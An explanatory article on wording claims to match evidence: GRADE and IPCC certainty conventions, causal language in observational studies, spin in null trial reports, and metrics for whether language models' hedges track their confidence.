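Under GRADE, the size of the effect comes from the best estimate, and the width of the confidence interval affects only the certainty. Suppose the best estimate is that a treatment raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, where 1 point matters to patients, but the interval runs from −1.2 to 4.2. If the trials were also at risk of bias, the report should say that the treatment may increase quality of life, though many writers would report "no effect" because the interval includes zero. If the estimate were 0.3, the report should say that the treatment may have little to no effect.

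The size of an effect also depends on how common the problem already was. A 16% relative reduction in hip fractures prevents about 3 fractures per 1,000 people if 20 per 1,000 would otherwise have had one, which most people would call small. If 200 per 1,000 would otherwise have had one, it prevents 32. The relative reduction alone is therefore not enough for a model to choose between "slightly" and "large".

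Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people who produce or use reviews. Nearly all agreed that a conclusion should reflect both the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence, but they liked few of the words for low certainty. About half rejected "appears", which some thought sounded supernatural, and the team dropped it. The team kept "suggests" even though 57% called it unacceptable, above the 40% threshold they had set for revising a wording. Some respondents complained that "may" could mean "may or may not". The phrases are therefore a convention with a clear definition, and readers who don't know the definition may interpret them differently.

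The table appeals to developers because a program can check it. Reviewers' software already uses the two ratings to generate a draft sentence. Producing the ratings is the difficult part, because reviewers have to decide how much each flaw matters and often disagree about borderline cases.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for how probable an outcome is and how good the grounds for a finding are. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define the *likelihood* scale in numbers:

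| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an author can follow the table and still claim too little, for example by writing "likely" about an outcome with a 99% probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an explicit range, such as 90–95%, when an author has one.

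*Confidence* has five levels, from very low to very high, and the guidance warns against reading them as probabilities. Authors judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. What they may write depends on the combination:

| Grounds for the finding | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| Limited evidence and low agreement | only those terms, with no confidence level |
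| Robust evidence or high agreement, but not both | a confidence level or probability if possible, otherwise the terms for evidence and agreement |
| Robust evidence and high agreement | a confidence level or a probability |

Authors should use a likelihood term for an outcome only when their confidence is high or very high. If the evidence is overwhelming, they may state the finding as plain fact. They should always write a *traceable account*, a passage in the chapter that explains how they judged the evidence and agreement.

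The guidance forbids authors to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. A resampling score can't make this distinction. A model asked to predict a fair coin toss might say heads half the time, and a model that has half-learned an obscure date might give each of two years half the time. Both answers score 0.5, but the reader should look up the date, whereas there is nothing more to know about the coin toss.

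The IPCC still used this scheme in its Sixth Assessment Report, though experience with it has been mixed. *Confident, likely, or both?* recounts complaints that the previous report applied the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between them are still unclear. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* surveyed experts, who gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Even experts apparently merge the two scales. A chatbot that used both would need to explain them, and a general reader would probably do better with one probability and a sentence about its basis.

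### Causal wording for observational studies

GRADE and many medical journals have different rules for wording the findings of observational studies. GRADE keeps the causal verb but lowers the certainty, so weak observational evidence about a treatment becomes "may reduce". Santesso and colleagues reserve "may be associated with" for reviews of prognosis, which are about who will get ill rather than what a treatment does. The journals instead remove the causal verb without changing the certainty. In *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies*, Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo (2024) quote instructions for authors from the American medical journal *JAMA*, which state that causal language "should be used only for randomized clinical trials". Other studies must report associations. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, the *New England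 Journal of Medicine* has a similar rule.

The rule exists because observational studies have badly misled doctors. Silicon Canals reports that analyses of the US Nurses' Health Study linked oestrogen therapy after the menopause with less heart disease. Randomised trials later found the opposite, except in younger women, who benefited.

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued against the rule in 2018. He accepted that association is not causation, but objected that most researchers who run these studies want to know about an effect, and that the analysis they need depends on that aim. They have to adjust for confounders, factors such as income that influence both coffee drinking and depression, if they want to estimate what coffee does to depression, but not if they only want to describe how common depression is among coffee drinkers. If a paper mentions only an "association", readers can't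 tell which question the researchers were asking or whether the analysis was the right one. On this view, "causal" describes what a study aims to estimate, regardless of how well it does so.

Dahabreh, a statistical editor at *JAMA*, and Bibbins-Domingo, its editor in chief, largely agree. They add that randomisation alone is a poor test, because a trial that lost many of its participants can be less trustworthy than a careful observational study. They want researchers to state the causal question, the quantity that would answer it, the design, the assumptions and the method, and then either defend a causal interpretation or drop it. They concede that, other things being equal, causal conclusions from observational data are more speculative than those from trials.

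Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025), in *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data*, turn the argument into a procedure. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, and then use the observational data to imitate it. For coffee, the protocol would specify who could take part, how much they would drink, when follow-up began and how the researchers would measure depression. A one-time survey cannot imitate this trial because it has no follow-up.

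In practice, banning causal verbs seems to push some causal claims into nouns and advice, which further supports the rule's critics. Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, examined 60 observational studies that *The BMJ* published in 2018. They judged 48% of the abstracts consistently causal, 32% consistently non-causal and 20% inconsistent. Some of the inconsistent abstracts reported an association and then recommended acting on it, which makes sense only if the link is causal. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* found the term "risk factor" in 59 of 66 articles, some of whose authors treated risk factors as things to change.

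Cautious wording doesn't always make readers cautious. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, participants read abstracts of non-experimental studies in either plain causal language or ambiguous statistical language, such as "predicts". They rated the ambiguous versions as better research and thought those versions supported policy recommendations at least as well.

Defenders of the rule can cite newer experiments that Calvin Isch and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, readers were more likely to believe a finding was causal when the abstract used causal phrasing. The effect weakened when the abstract clearly labelled the study's design and used only explicitly associational language. The two sets of results are compatible if the harm comes mostly from words like "predicts", which readers can take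 as causal or not. "Associated with", next to a plain statement that nobody assigned the treatment, may work much better.

Another reply is that data alone can almost never verify the assumptions, as Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo acknowledge. A specialist can weigh the claim that a study measured every important confounder, but someone reading a chatbot's summary usually can't, and may remember only that coffee reduces depression.

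Journals are starting to relax the rule. In a 2026 editorial, *Improving causal inference research in general medical journals*, Feeney, Islam and Kurth report that *The BMJ* now decides case by case. They endorse advice from Jeremy Labrecque and Katrina Kezios that researchers with a causal question should report a causal estimate and the assumptions that connect it to the true effect.

### What a model should write about such a study

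The dispute affects which sentence developers should reward. Suppose that researchers follow 10,000 adults for five years to find out whether coffee prevents depression, and adjust for income, sleep and illness. The three approaches lead to different sentences, and a classifier built on the categories of Yu and colleagues would probably grade each one differently:

| Approach | Sentence | Likely category |
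|---|---|---|
| *JAMA*'s rule | Coffee drinking was associated with less depression. | correlational |
| GRADE, if this were the only evidence and rated low | Coffee may reduce depression. | conditional causal |
| Labrecque and Kezios | The researchers estimate that coffee reduced depression, assuming they accounted for everything that affects both. | direct causal |

A scoring rule that penalised every causal verb in a summary of an observational study would mark the second and third sentences as errors. A rule based on GRADE might mark the first as evasive, because it doesn't answer the researchers' question.

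Copying the wording of published abstracts wouldn't be enough to teach an AI how strongly to word its claims. Olarte Parra and colleagues classed 19 abstracts as consistently non-causal, but the full text of 11 of those papers suggested a causal aim. A model trained to imitate abstracts could therefore learn to choose verbs based on the journal rather than the study.

Under a better target, the model would name the study design and use a causal verb only if the researchers asked a causal question and defended their assumptions. It would state the most doubtful assumption in the same sentence, where a reader is least likely to miss it. Otherwise, it would write "associated with" and leave out any advice that relies on a causal effect. For the one-off coffee survey, the wording would be the same as under *JAMA*'s rule. This target is harder to apply than a ban or a lookup table because the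 model or its judge has to read the methods section.

### An agent's own experiments

An AI agent that runs its own experiments has a complete record of what it did, which readers of a published paper rarely see. Because the agent chooses which setting to change, it can often justify causal wording. Its evidence is more likely to be weak because it did too few runs, used poor controls or skipped checks.

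Suppose an agent tests a new way of training an image classifier and measures 83% accuracy, compared with 81% for the old way, and that repeated runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one run of each method, the standard error of the difference is √(1 + 1), or about 1.4 points, so luck could easily explain the 2-point gap. The agent should then give both figures and state that it ran each method once. With five runs of each and the same averages, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The agent could then write that the new method raised accuracy by about 2 points on this test.

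Causal wording also requires that nothing else changed. If the new method also trained for longer, the agent can't tell which change raised the accuracy. The agent can adapt the checks that Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo recommend for observational research. For a negative control, it could make a change that should have no effect and see whether the score still changes. It could also vary its assumptions or repeat the comparison on different data.

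Failed attempts are evidence too. If the agent tried 20 new methods once each and none was actually better than the old one, the best score would still beat the average of the 20 by about 1.9 points by chance, which is nearly all of the apparent gain. "The new method scored 83%" would be true but badly misleading unless the agent added that this was the best of 20 attempts and that it had not repeated the run.

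The IPCC's traceable account is a good model for such a report, which should state how many runs the agent did, what it held constant, what it tried and dropped, and which checks it left undone. Resampling the agent's answer can't replace this record. Asking the agent 20 times whether the new method works would measure how consistently it answers, but the agent would still have only one run of each method as evidence.

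## How researchers overstate their results

Overstated results in published papers can affect a language model both in training and in use. If the reports of disappointing trials in its training text usually end by praising the treatment, the model becomes likely to end such reports with praise too. Users later ask the model to summarise papers of the same kind, often from the abstract alone. If the abstract is misleading, even an accurate summary of it will misdescribe the trial.

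### The main forms of spin

Spin is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than they are, intentionally or not. Most studies that count spin follow Boutron and colleagues' *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010). That paper examined only randomised trials with no statistically significant difference in the *primary outcome*, the result that researchers name in advance as the main test of a treatment. In such a null trial, chance could easily explain the difference between the groups. A report of the trial contains spin if it still presents the treatment as beneficial or distracts readers from the null result.

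Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 patients with depression to a new drug or an older one, and choose the depression score after eight weeks as the primary outcome. Scores fall by 8 points on the new drug and 7 on the old one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points in favour of the old drug to 3.5 in favour of the new one, so the trial doesn't show which is better. The researchers could still write any sentence in the table below. The last column shows how many abstracts from 93 null trials of heart and circulation treatments used the same tactic, according to *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019).

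| Form of spin | Example | Abstracts, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing a secondary outcome | Patients taking the new drug slept better than those taking the old one. | 13 |
| Stressing a subgroup | Among women over 50, depression scores were lower with the new drug. | 10 |
| Stressing change within a group | Depression scores fell by 8 points in patients taking the new drug. | 8 |
| Claiming equivalence | The new drug worked as well as the old one. | 9 |
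| Recommending the treatment | The new drug could be a useful option for patients with depression. | 1 |

Researchers reporting a trial can choose from many secondary outcomes and subgroups. If a drug has no effect and they test ten separate subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference, in either direction, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The sentence about change within a group leaves out the comparison the researchers ran the trial to make. Depression often eases without treatment, and patients on the old drug improved nearly as much as those on the new one.

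To claim equivalence, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and show that the whole confidence interval falls inside that margin. If the margin were 1 point, this trial would not show equivalence, because the old drug could be better by 1.5 points.

Researchers often overstate a result in several ways at once. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) describes a null trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In their report, the researchers mentioned a "trend favoring" one treatment, highlighted how well patients tolerated it and suggested that the treatments were comparable, which they had not designed the trial to show. In the report of another null trial, the researchers blamed the result on immature data and differences between the groups at the start, then called the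 treatment an important option.

None of the example sentences contains a booster, and the recommendation contains the hedge "could", so a program that counted such words would find nothing wrong. Grading each sentence on the four dimensions of claim strength wouldn't catch the sentence about sleep either, if the trial showed that patients slept better. That sentence misleads because the writer put it where the primary outcome should be. To detect this, a judge model needs access to the trial's primary outcome and has to check whether the summary reports it.

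Spin and hedging often go together. Khan and colleagues graded the spin in 41 abstract conclusions as low, moderate or high. They graded only 5 as high, meaning that the conclusion did not acknowledge the null result, express any uncertainty or call for more trials. They graded 30 as low, often because the writers acknowledged the null result and then emphasised something more encouraging.

Researchers also make the opposite mistake of treating a null result as proof that a treatment has no benefit. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* covers 120 treatment comparisons from 94 trial reports. Researchers concluded that the treatment had no benefit in 54% of the comparisons, and only 3 of the 94 reports mentioned uncertainty in their conclusions. The antidepressant trial couldn't support a claim of no benefit either, because its interval includes an advantage of 3.5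 points. A model trained to avoid praising failed treatments could easily learn to make this mistake instead.

### How common spin is

Boutron and colleagues examined 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and found 72 suitable null trials. They identified spin in 18% of the titles and 58% of the abstracts' conclusions, but in only 50% of the conclusions in the main text. Almost a quarter of the abstracts' conclusions discussed only how well the treatment worked. Reviewers have since repeated the analysis in other fields, for example in *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2023).

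| Review | Trials | Share with spin |
|---|---|---|
| Boutron and colleagues (2010) | 72 null trials in any field | 58% of abstract conclusions |
| Khan and colleagues | 93 null trials of heart and circulation treatments | 48% of abstract conclusions, 57% of abstracts |
| Guo and colleagues | 51 null trials in children's dentistry | 76% of abstract conclusions, 78% of abstracts |
| Singstock and colleagues | 71 myeloma trials, null or not | 35% of trials |

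The myeloma figure looks low mainly because most of those trials succeeded. Singstock and colleagues found spin in 14 of the 22 null trials (64%), 9 of the 46 that met their primary goal, and 2 of the 3 whose primary outcome they couldn't assess. Among null trials alone, the rate of spin in myeloma is close to the rates in the other fields.

The amount of spin reviewers find also depends on where they look. Khan and colleagues found it in the main text of 67% of the papers, ten points more than in the abstracts, partly because a full paper has more sections where it can occur. Khan's team took trials from six leading medical journals and Guo's from five specialist dental ones, so stricter editing may explain some of the gap between 48% and 76%. Spotting spin also takes judgement. Khan's two reviewers agreed well but far from perfectly, with kappas between 0.64 and 0.79 depending on the section,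 and another team might classify some papers differently. Differences of about ten points between reviews therefore probably mean little.

Funding source is a poor predictor of spin. In the myeloma trials, spin was more common with nonprofit funding (8 of 12) than with full or partial industry funding (14 of 54). However, only 42% of the nonprofit trials met their primary goal, compared with 81% of those funded only by drug companies, so the nonprofit researchers more often had disappointing results to explain. When Singstock and colleagues accounted for several such factors together, only failure to meet the primary goal still predicted spin. Khan and colleagues found no link between spin and industry funding or authors' conflicts of interest.

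Checking only the conclusion would miss many of these cases. In the myeloma review, 63 of the 71 trials had conclusions that agreed with the primary result, yet 25 trials had spin. At least 17 of those 25 therefore had conclusions that agreed with the primary result.

### Causal wording in observational research

Research on spin deals mostly with trials. In observational studies, the usual concern is causal verbs. Wang and Yu applied their causal-wording classifier to the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts and found a causal claim in 31%. The published version, *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?* (Wang and Yu, 2026), extends the analysis to 91,933 abstracts and reports 31.7%. Both figures leave out conclusions that claimed no relationship. They also count "may reduce" as correlational, and would be higher if such wording counted as causal.

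Some observational studies can justify a causal verb, and Wang and Yu did not grade the evidence in each one, so these percentages are not error rates. After adjusting for topic, study design and journal, they found that the odds of a causal claim were nearly twice as high for papers from Italy as for papers from the United States. Less experienced authors and smaller teams also made more causal claims. The wording did follow study design to some extent, as it should, since the odds were about 29% lower for cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one point in time.

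Isch and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania focused on cross-sectional studies, where causal claims are hardest to defend. They classified 194,631 social science papers, leaving out those whose designs can support a causal conclusion under stated assumptions. According to Silicon Canals, 46.3% used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract. The share stayed near 20% from 1980 to 2000, then rose to more than 60% by 2024. That year it ranged from 46% in sociology to 84% in business research. If newer papers make up a large part of a model's training text, that text will contain a lot of causal language about correlational data.

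Isch's team think the classification missed some causal wording, which would make 46.3% slightly too low. But when two of them checked a sample of papers from prestigious journals, only 68% were strictly cross-sectional, so some of the causal claims may have had better support than the team assumed.

Higher-ranked social science journals used causal wording more often. It appeared in 54% of abstracts from journals above the median rank and 43% from those below it. In Wang and Yu's medical studies, higher-ranked journals used causal wording less, possibly because of rules like *JAMA*'s. One newer journal in the Pennsylvania sample explicitly disallows causal claims, but 12.9% of its papers still made them.

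### Guidelines, press releases and news

Claims can become stronger as other writers repeat them. Wang, Wei and Labrecque (2026), in *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, compared four sets of diabetes guidelines with the studies they cite. A causal language jump occurs when a guideline makes a stronger causal claim than the studies it cites. They sampled 300 statements about prevention and treatment without drugs, found 114 that were causal, and rated the causal strength of each statement and of the matching sentence in each cited study.

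In 31 of the 114 guideline statements (27%), the causal claim was stronger than in any cited study. The number rose to 54 (47%) when the team also required the study to match the content of the guideline's claim. For example, one guideline set a weight-loss goal of 5–7%, but the research it cited reported that losing weight reduced diabetes and gave no ideal amount. Of 83 recommendations, 29 needed stronger causal evidence than the surrounding text supplied.

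A jump can be justified. One paper reported that a programme to help people stop smoking was "associated with" nearly four times the likelihood of long-term success. The guideline stated that quit rates increased when diabetes clinics offered such help, which the team counted as a jump. But the study was a randomised trial, so the guideline's wording may fit the evidence better than the paper's. Guideline writers can also combine several modest studies into a stronger case, or draw on knowledge they don't cite. Wang and colleagues could not tell safe jumps from dangerous ones by wording alone, and they want guideline writers to explain their reasoning. A program that compared only the verbs in a summary and its source would have the same difficulty.

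University press offices can also exaggerate results. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared health papers with the universities' press releases and the resulting news stories. News stories were more likely to exaggerate when the press release had already done so, which suggests that some of the exaggeration starts before journalists write their stories. Luke Bratton and colleagues reported in 2020 that overstated causal claims in press releases had since become less common.

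The studies that reach the most people may be among the worst reported. *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles* (Haber, Smith and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 50 health studies shared widely on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, and 64 news stories about them. Reviewers trained in causal inference judged the language too strong for the evidence in 34% of the papers and 48% of the stories. They also found that 58% of the stories misreported the study's question, results, treatment or population. The studies were chosen for their popularity, so these percentages don't describe health research or journalism in general, but they may describe quite well what a model with web search finds when a user asks about a study in the news.

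### What spin does to readers

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested whether spin misleads experts, using 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials. Each pair consisted of the published abstract of a null trial, with spin in its conclusion, and a version the team had rewritten to remove the spin. The team randomly assigned 300 clinicians with research experience to read one abstract, half with spin and half without. Because both versions described the same trial, any systematic difference in the clinicians' answers must have come from the reporting.

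The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average ratings as 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the effect could be negligible or nearly twice as large. On average, both groups still doubted the treatment. Clinicians who read the spun versions also rated the trials as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1), so some of them may have noticed a problem and still rated the treatment more favorably.

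Patients and caregivers reacted more strongly in later experiments with news stories. Boutron, in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, reports how beneficial readers thought a treatment would be, also from 0 to 10:

| Research in the news story | With spin | Without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Early trials without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 |
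| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 |

The differences of 1.7 to 2.3 points are two to three times the effect on clinicians. Patients may have less knowledge to help them resist spin, but news stories may also contain more spin than abstracts do. The experiments differed in both their readers and their texts, so they can't show how much each explanation contributes.

In an experiment described by Silicon Canals, the Pennsylvania team tested causal wording on 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person read one of 28 real social science abstracts. One group read the original, with its causal phrasing, and another read a version rewritten in strictly associational language. A third read the original with a note that a cross-sectional study cannot establish causation on its own. A fourth also received feedback, labelled as coming from an AI, that pointed out the problems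 of interpretation.

All three changes made people less likely to agree that the study provided causal evidence, although the average answer stayed on the "agree" side of the scale. The team then asked participants to summarise the study in their own words and used a program to find causal claims in the summaries:

| Version of the abstract | Summaries with a causal claim |
|---|---|
| Original | 71.3% |
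| Original with note | 64.2% |
| Original with note and AI feedback | 59.4% |
| Associational rewrite | 49.6% |

The drop with the note alone was small enough to be due to chance. For a model that writes summaries, choosing the right verb therefore looks more effective than using a causal verb and adding a caveat. No group read both the associational rewrite and the note, so the experiment doesn't show whether combining them would work better.

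Better wording also had only a limited effect. Half of the people who read the associational rewrite still described the finding as causal. When the researchers asked whether changing one factor would change the other, they found no significant difference between the original and any of the three alternatives. A fifth group gave their opinions before and after reading an abstract, and changed them only slightly. Many participants probably already had a view of the subject.

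## Measuring whether hedges follow the model's confidence

Decisiveness and intrinsic confidence both run from 0 to 1, so subtracting one from the other gives the size of a mismatch. Yona and colleagues turn this into a *faithfulness score* for a response:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness of A − confidence in A|,

where the average covers every assertion A in the response.

Suppose a model says a composer was born in Leeds, with an intrinsic confidence of 0.6. "Almost certainly Leeds" has a decisiveness of about 0.95, so it scores 1 − |0.95 − 0.6| = 0.65. "Probably Leeds" has a decisiveness of about 0.7, so it scores 0.9.

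The score ignores the direction of the error. Wording with a decisiveness of 0.25 would also score 0.65, although it understates the model's confidence. A developer who wants to fix a model therefore also needs the signed gap between decisiveness and confidence. The score is also an average over the response's assertions, so easy ones can offset a badly worded one. If the model adds the composer's nationality, states it flatly and is fully confident of it, the response with "almost certainly Leeds" rises from 0.65 to (1 + 0.65) ÷ 2, or about 0.83.

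### Averaging over confidence levels

The average score on a test depends heavily on how hard the questions are. For a model that never hedges, decisiveness is always 1, so the score for each answer equals the model's confidence in it. The model would average 0.9 on questions where its mean confidence is 0.9 and 0.5 on questions where its mean confidence is 0.5, even though it writes the same way on both.

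Yona and colleagues remove this effect with conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten confidence bands of equal width, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1, average the faithfulness scores within each band, and then average the ten results with equal weight. This estimates how faithful the model would be if its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, the average of all values between 0 and 1, whatever the questions.

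Researchers often describe 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence, but this is only partly right. If a model gives every answer the same decisiveness *c*, its expected score is

cMFG = 1 − (*c*² + (1 − *c*)²) ÷ 2.

A model that stated every answer flatly (*c* = 1) would score 0.5. One that said "probably" (0.7) every time would score 0.71, and one that called every answer a fifty-fifty guess would score 0.75. Readers could not tell from any of these models' wording which answers to doubt. A model that chose its wording at random would score 0.5 if it picked between the two ends of the scale, but about 0.67 if it picked evenly from the whole range. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its confidence, unless the researchers also show that decisiveness rises and falls with confidence.

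Equal weighting can also give a few answers too much influence. If only 5 of 1,000 answers fall in the lowest band, those 5 determine a tenth of the final score.

### Measures that compare wording with the truth

Older measures leave out intrinsic confidence and test factual calibration. For answers in words, researchers can use decisiveness as the stated confidence. *Expected calibration error* sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap in each group:

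calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |share correct − mean stated confidence|.

The *Brier score* computes a squared error for each answer separately, then averages the results. The squared error is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

An example shows how they differ from faithfulness. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 it gives the same answer every time and is right 80% of the time. On the other 50, half of its repeated answers contradict the original, and it is right 40% of the time. It could word its answers in three ways:

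| Wording | Mean faithfulness | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges (1) | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The same hedge on every answer (0.6) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.24 |
| No hedge when consistent (1), "about even" when not (0.5) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.225 |

The uniform hedge has a calibration error of zero, although it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The simulated model that Yona, Geva and Matias used to show the downside of refusing to answer had a milder form of this weakness. Its calibration error was only about 0.014, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. They report that published methods mostly reach AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

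The Brier score improves when a model's wording separates right answers from wrong ones, so the matched wording scores slightly better. But the score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, and the result for any single answer depends mostly on luck. A wrong answer stated without a hedge also gets a penalty of 1 whether the model would repeat it every time or only half the time. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the score whether the model was unsure and didn't say so or was confident in its answer.

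Both measures reduce a phrase to a single probability, even when readers disagree about what it means. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure, *Faithfulness Divergence*, that accounts for this disagreement. Despite its name, it compares wording with the truth and does not use the model's own confidence.

Yeh and colleagues describe readers' interpretations of a sentence with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α ÷ (α + β), is the typical reading. The sum α + β, called the concentration, is larger when readers agree more closely. Once the truth is known, they update the curve by adding 1 to α if the answer was right or 1 to β if it was wrong. Then they calculate

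Faithfulness Divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated curve ‖ original curve),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Lower is better. The result is large when readers agreed on a high probability and the answer was wrong.

They tested the measure on answers from a small Llama model. Wrong answers with a mean reading of 0.81 and close agreement scored 2.93 on average, while those with a mean reading of 0.66 and little agreement scored 0.49. A version of the Brier score adapted to distributions gave the two groups much closer scores, 0.68 and 0.56.

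The weighting creates its own problem, because vague wording can get a better (lower) score whether or not the answer is right. For example, two phrases can both have a mean reading of 0.75 but concentrations of 20 and 2. The second phrase is vaguer, yet it scores 1.00 against the first's 1.44 when the answer is wrong, and 0.14 against 0.16 when it is right. A model trained to minimise this measure could learn to prefer words like "possible", which people interpret in very different ways. Yeh and colleagues warn that the measure is a diagnostic tool, not a training objective. Their "readers" were also three small language models that each rated a sentence three times, so the study measured agreement between models, not people.

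### Scores for short factual answers

Yona and colleagues published the first cMFG scores in 2024, for models that are now long out of date. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PopQA, which has questions about often obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which contains real user queries. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Even the most confident model had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA, so there was uncertainty to express.

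The team then tried three other prompts. One asked for a less specific answer when the model was unsure, one asked for a precise hedge, and one added four worked examples to the request for a hedge. Of the 40 combinations of model, prompt and question set, 39 scored between 0.51 and 0.63. The exception was the largest Gemini model, which scored 0.70 on PopQA when asked to hedge. The same model scored only 0.53 on PopQA when the prompt included examples, and only 0.59 on Natural Questions when it did not. Even 0.70 is below the 0.75 a model would get by calling every answer a fifty-fifty guess. In plots for two of the best combinations, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, which confirms that the hedges were mostly misplaced.

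These scores leave out questions that a model declined to answer. The share of such questions rose from 1% with the ordinary prompt to 10% when the prompt asked the model to hedge. A model that declined only when unsure would get no credit for doing so. The judge also looked only for explicit hedges, so it could miss the doubt in an answer like "either 1908 or 1919".

In May 2026, Yona, Geva and Matias wrote that state-of-the-art models typically score 0.5 to 0.7. They gave no data or citation for that range, so it is best treated as an informed summary. If it is right, typical scores had not moved clearly beyond the range of the 2024 tests, and a model could get any of these typical scores with wording that does not depend on its confidence.

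### Reasoning models

Reasoning models often write remarks such as "wait, maybe I made a mistake" as they work through a problem. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the wording of each reasoning step matches the model's confidence in that step. It tested seven open models, some trained for reasoning and some not, on questions in mathematics, science, law and multi-step deduction.

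Ordinary resampling works badly here because a second attempt at the same problem may take a different route. Gani and colleagues therefore kept the earlier steps fixed, had the model continue ten times, and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step. They also estimated confidence in two other ways. The table gives the average scores for two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B. The last column gives the rank correlation between a step's decisiveness and the model's confidence in it, averaged over models, tasks and prompts.

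| Estimate of confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B | Correlation with decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities: how sharply the model favours a few next tokens | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Hidden states: token probabilities weighted by links between steps, with some doubt carried over from earlier steps | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Resampling: share of ten continuations consistent with the step | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

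These scores can't be compared with the lower ones for short answers. A model's average confidence over a whole reasoning trace tends to fall in a narrow range, which leaves many of cMFG's ten confidence bands nearly empty. Gani and colleagues therefore use a variant, cMFG*, that covers only the range the model uses. This makes the estimate more stable but removes the fixed reference point of 0.5. If a model's confidence always lay between 0.7 and 0.9, wording with no hedges would score 0.8, and wording that always expressed a confidence of 0.8 would score 0.95.

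The correlations are more informative, but they depend heavily on how confidence is estimated. Decisiveness correlates moderately with token probabilities and hardly at all with resampling. This may be because token probabilities partly reflect the wording itself, so a sentence that sounds hesitant may also contain less predictable words. The scale for token probabilities is also somewhat arbitrary. The raw figure has no upper limit, so the team divided it by 8, based on the values they had observed, and capped the result at 1. A different divisor would change the gaps between confidence and decisiveness, but not the ranking of confidence scores below the cap.

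Training a model to reason made the match worse in the cleanest comparison. Gani and colleagues took two ordinary chat models and compared them with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. These are the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, with confidence estimated from hidden states:

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|
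| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| the same, trained on reasoning traces | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| the same, trained on reasoning traces | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The trained versions sounded far more hesitant, although their confidence rose slightly. They had apparently picked up the style of doubting and rechecking from the traces. Another model, Qwen3-8B, also sounded much less sure than its token probabilities implied, and scored between 0.55 and 0.59 on two question sets. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces sounded surer, had lower token-level confidence and scored about 0.79. The effect depends on the training data and the starting model, so a developer can't assume that reasoning training will improve or worsen the match.

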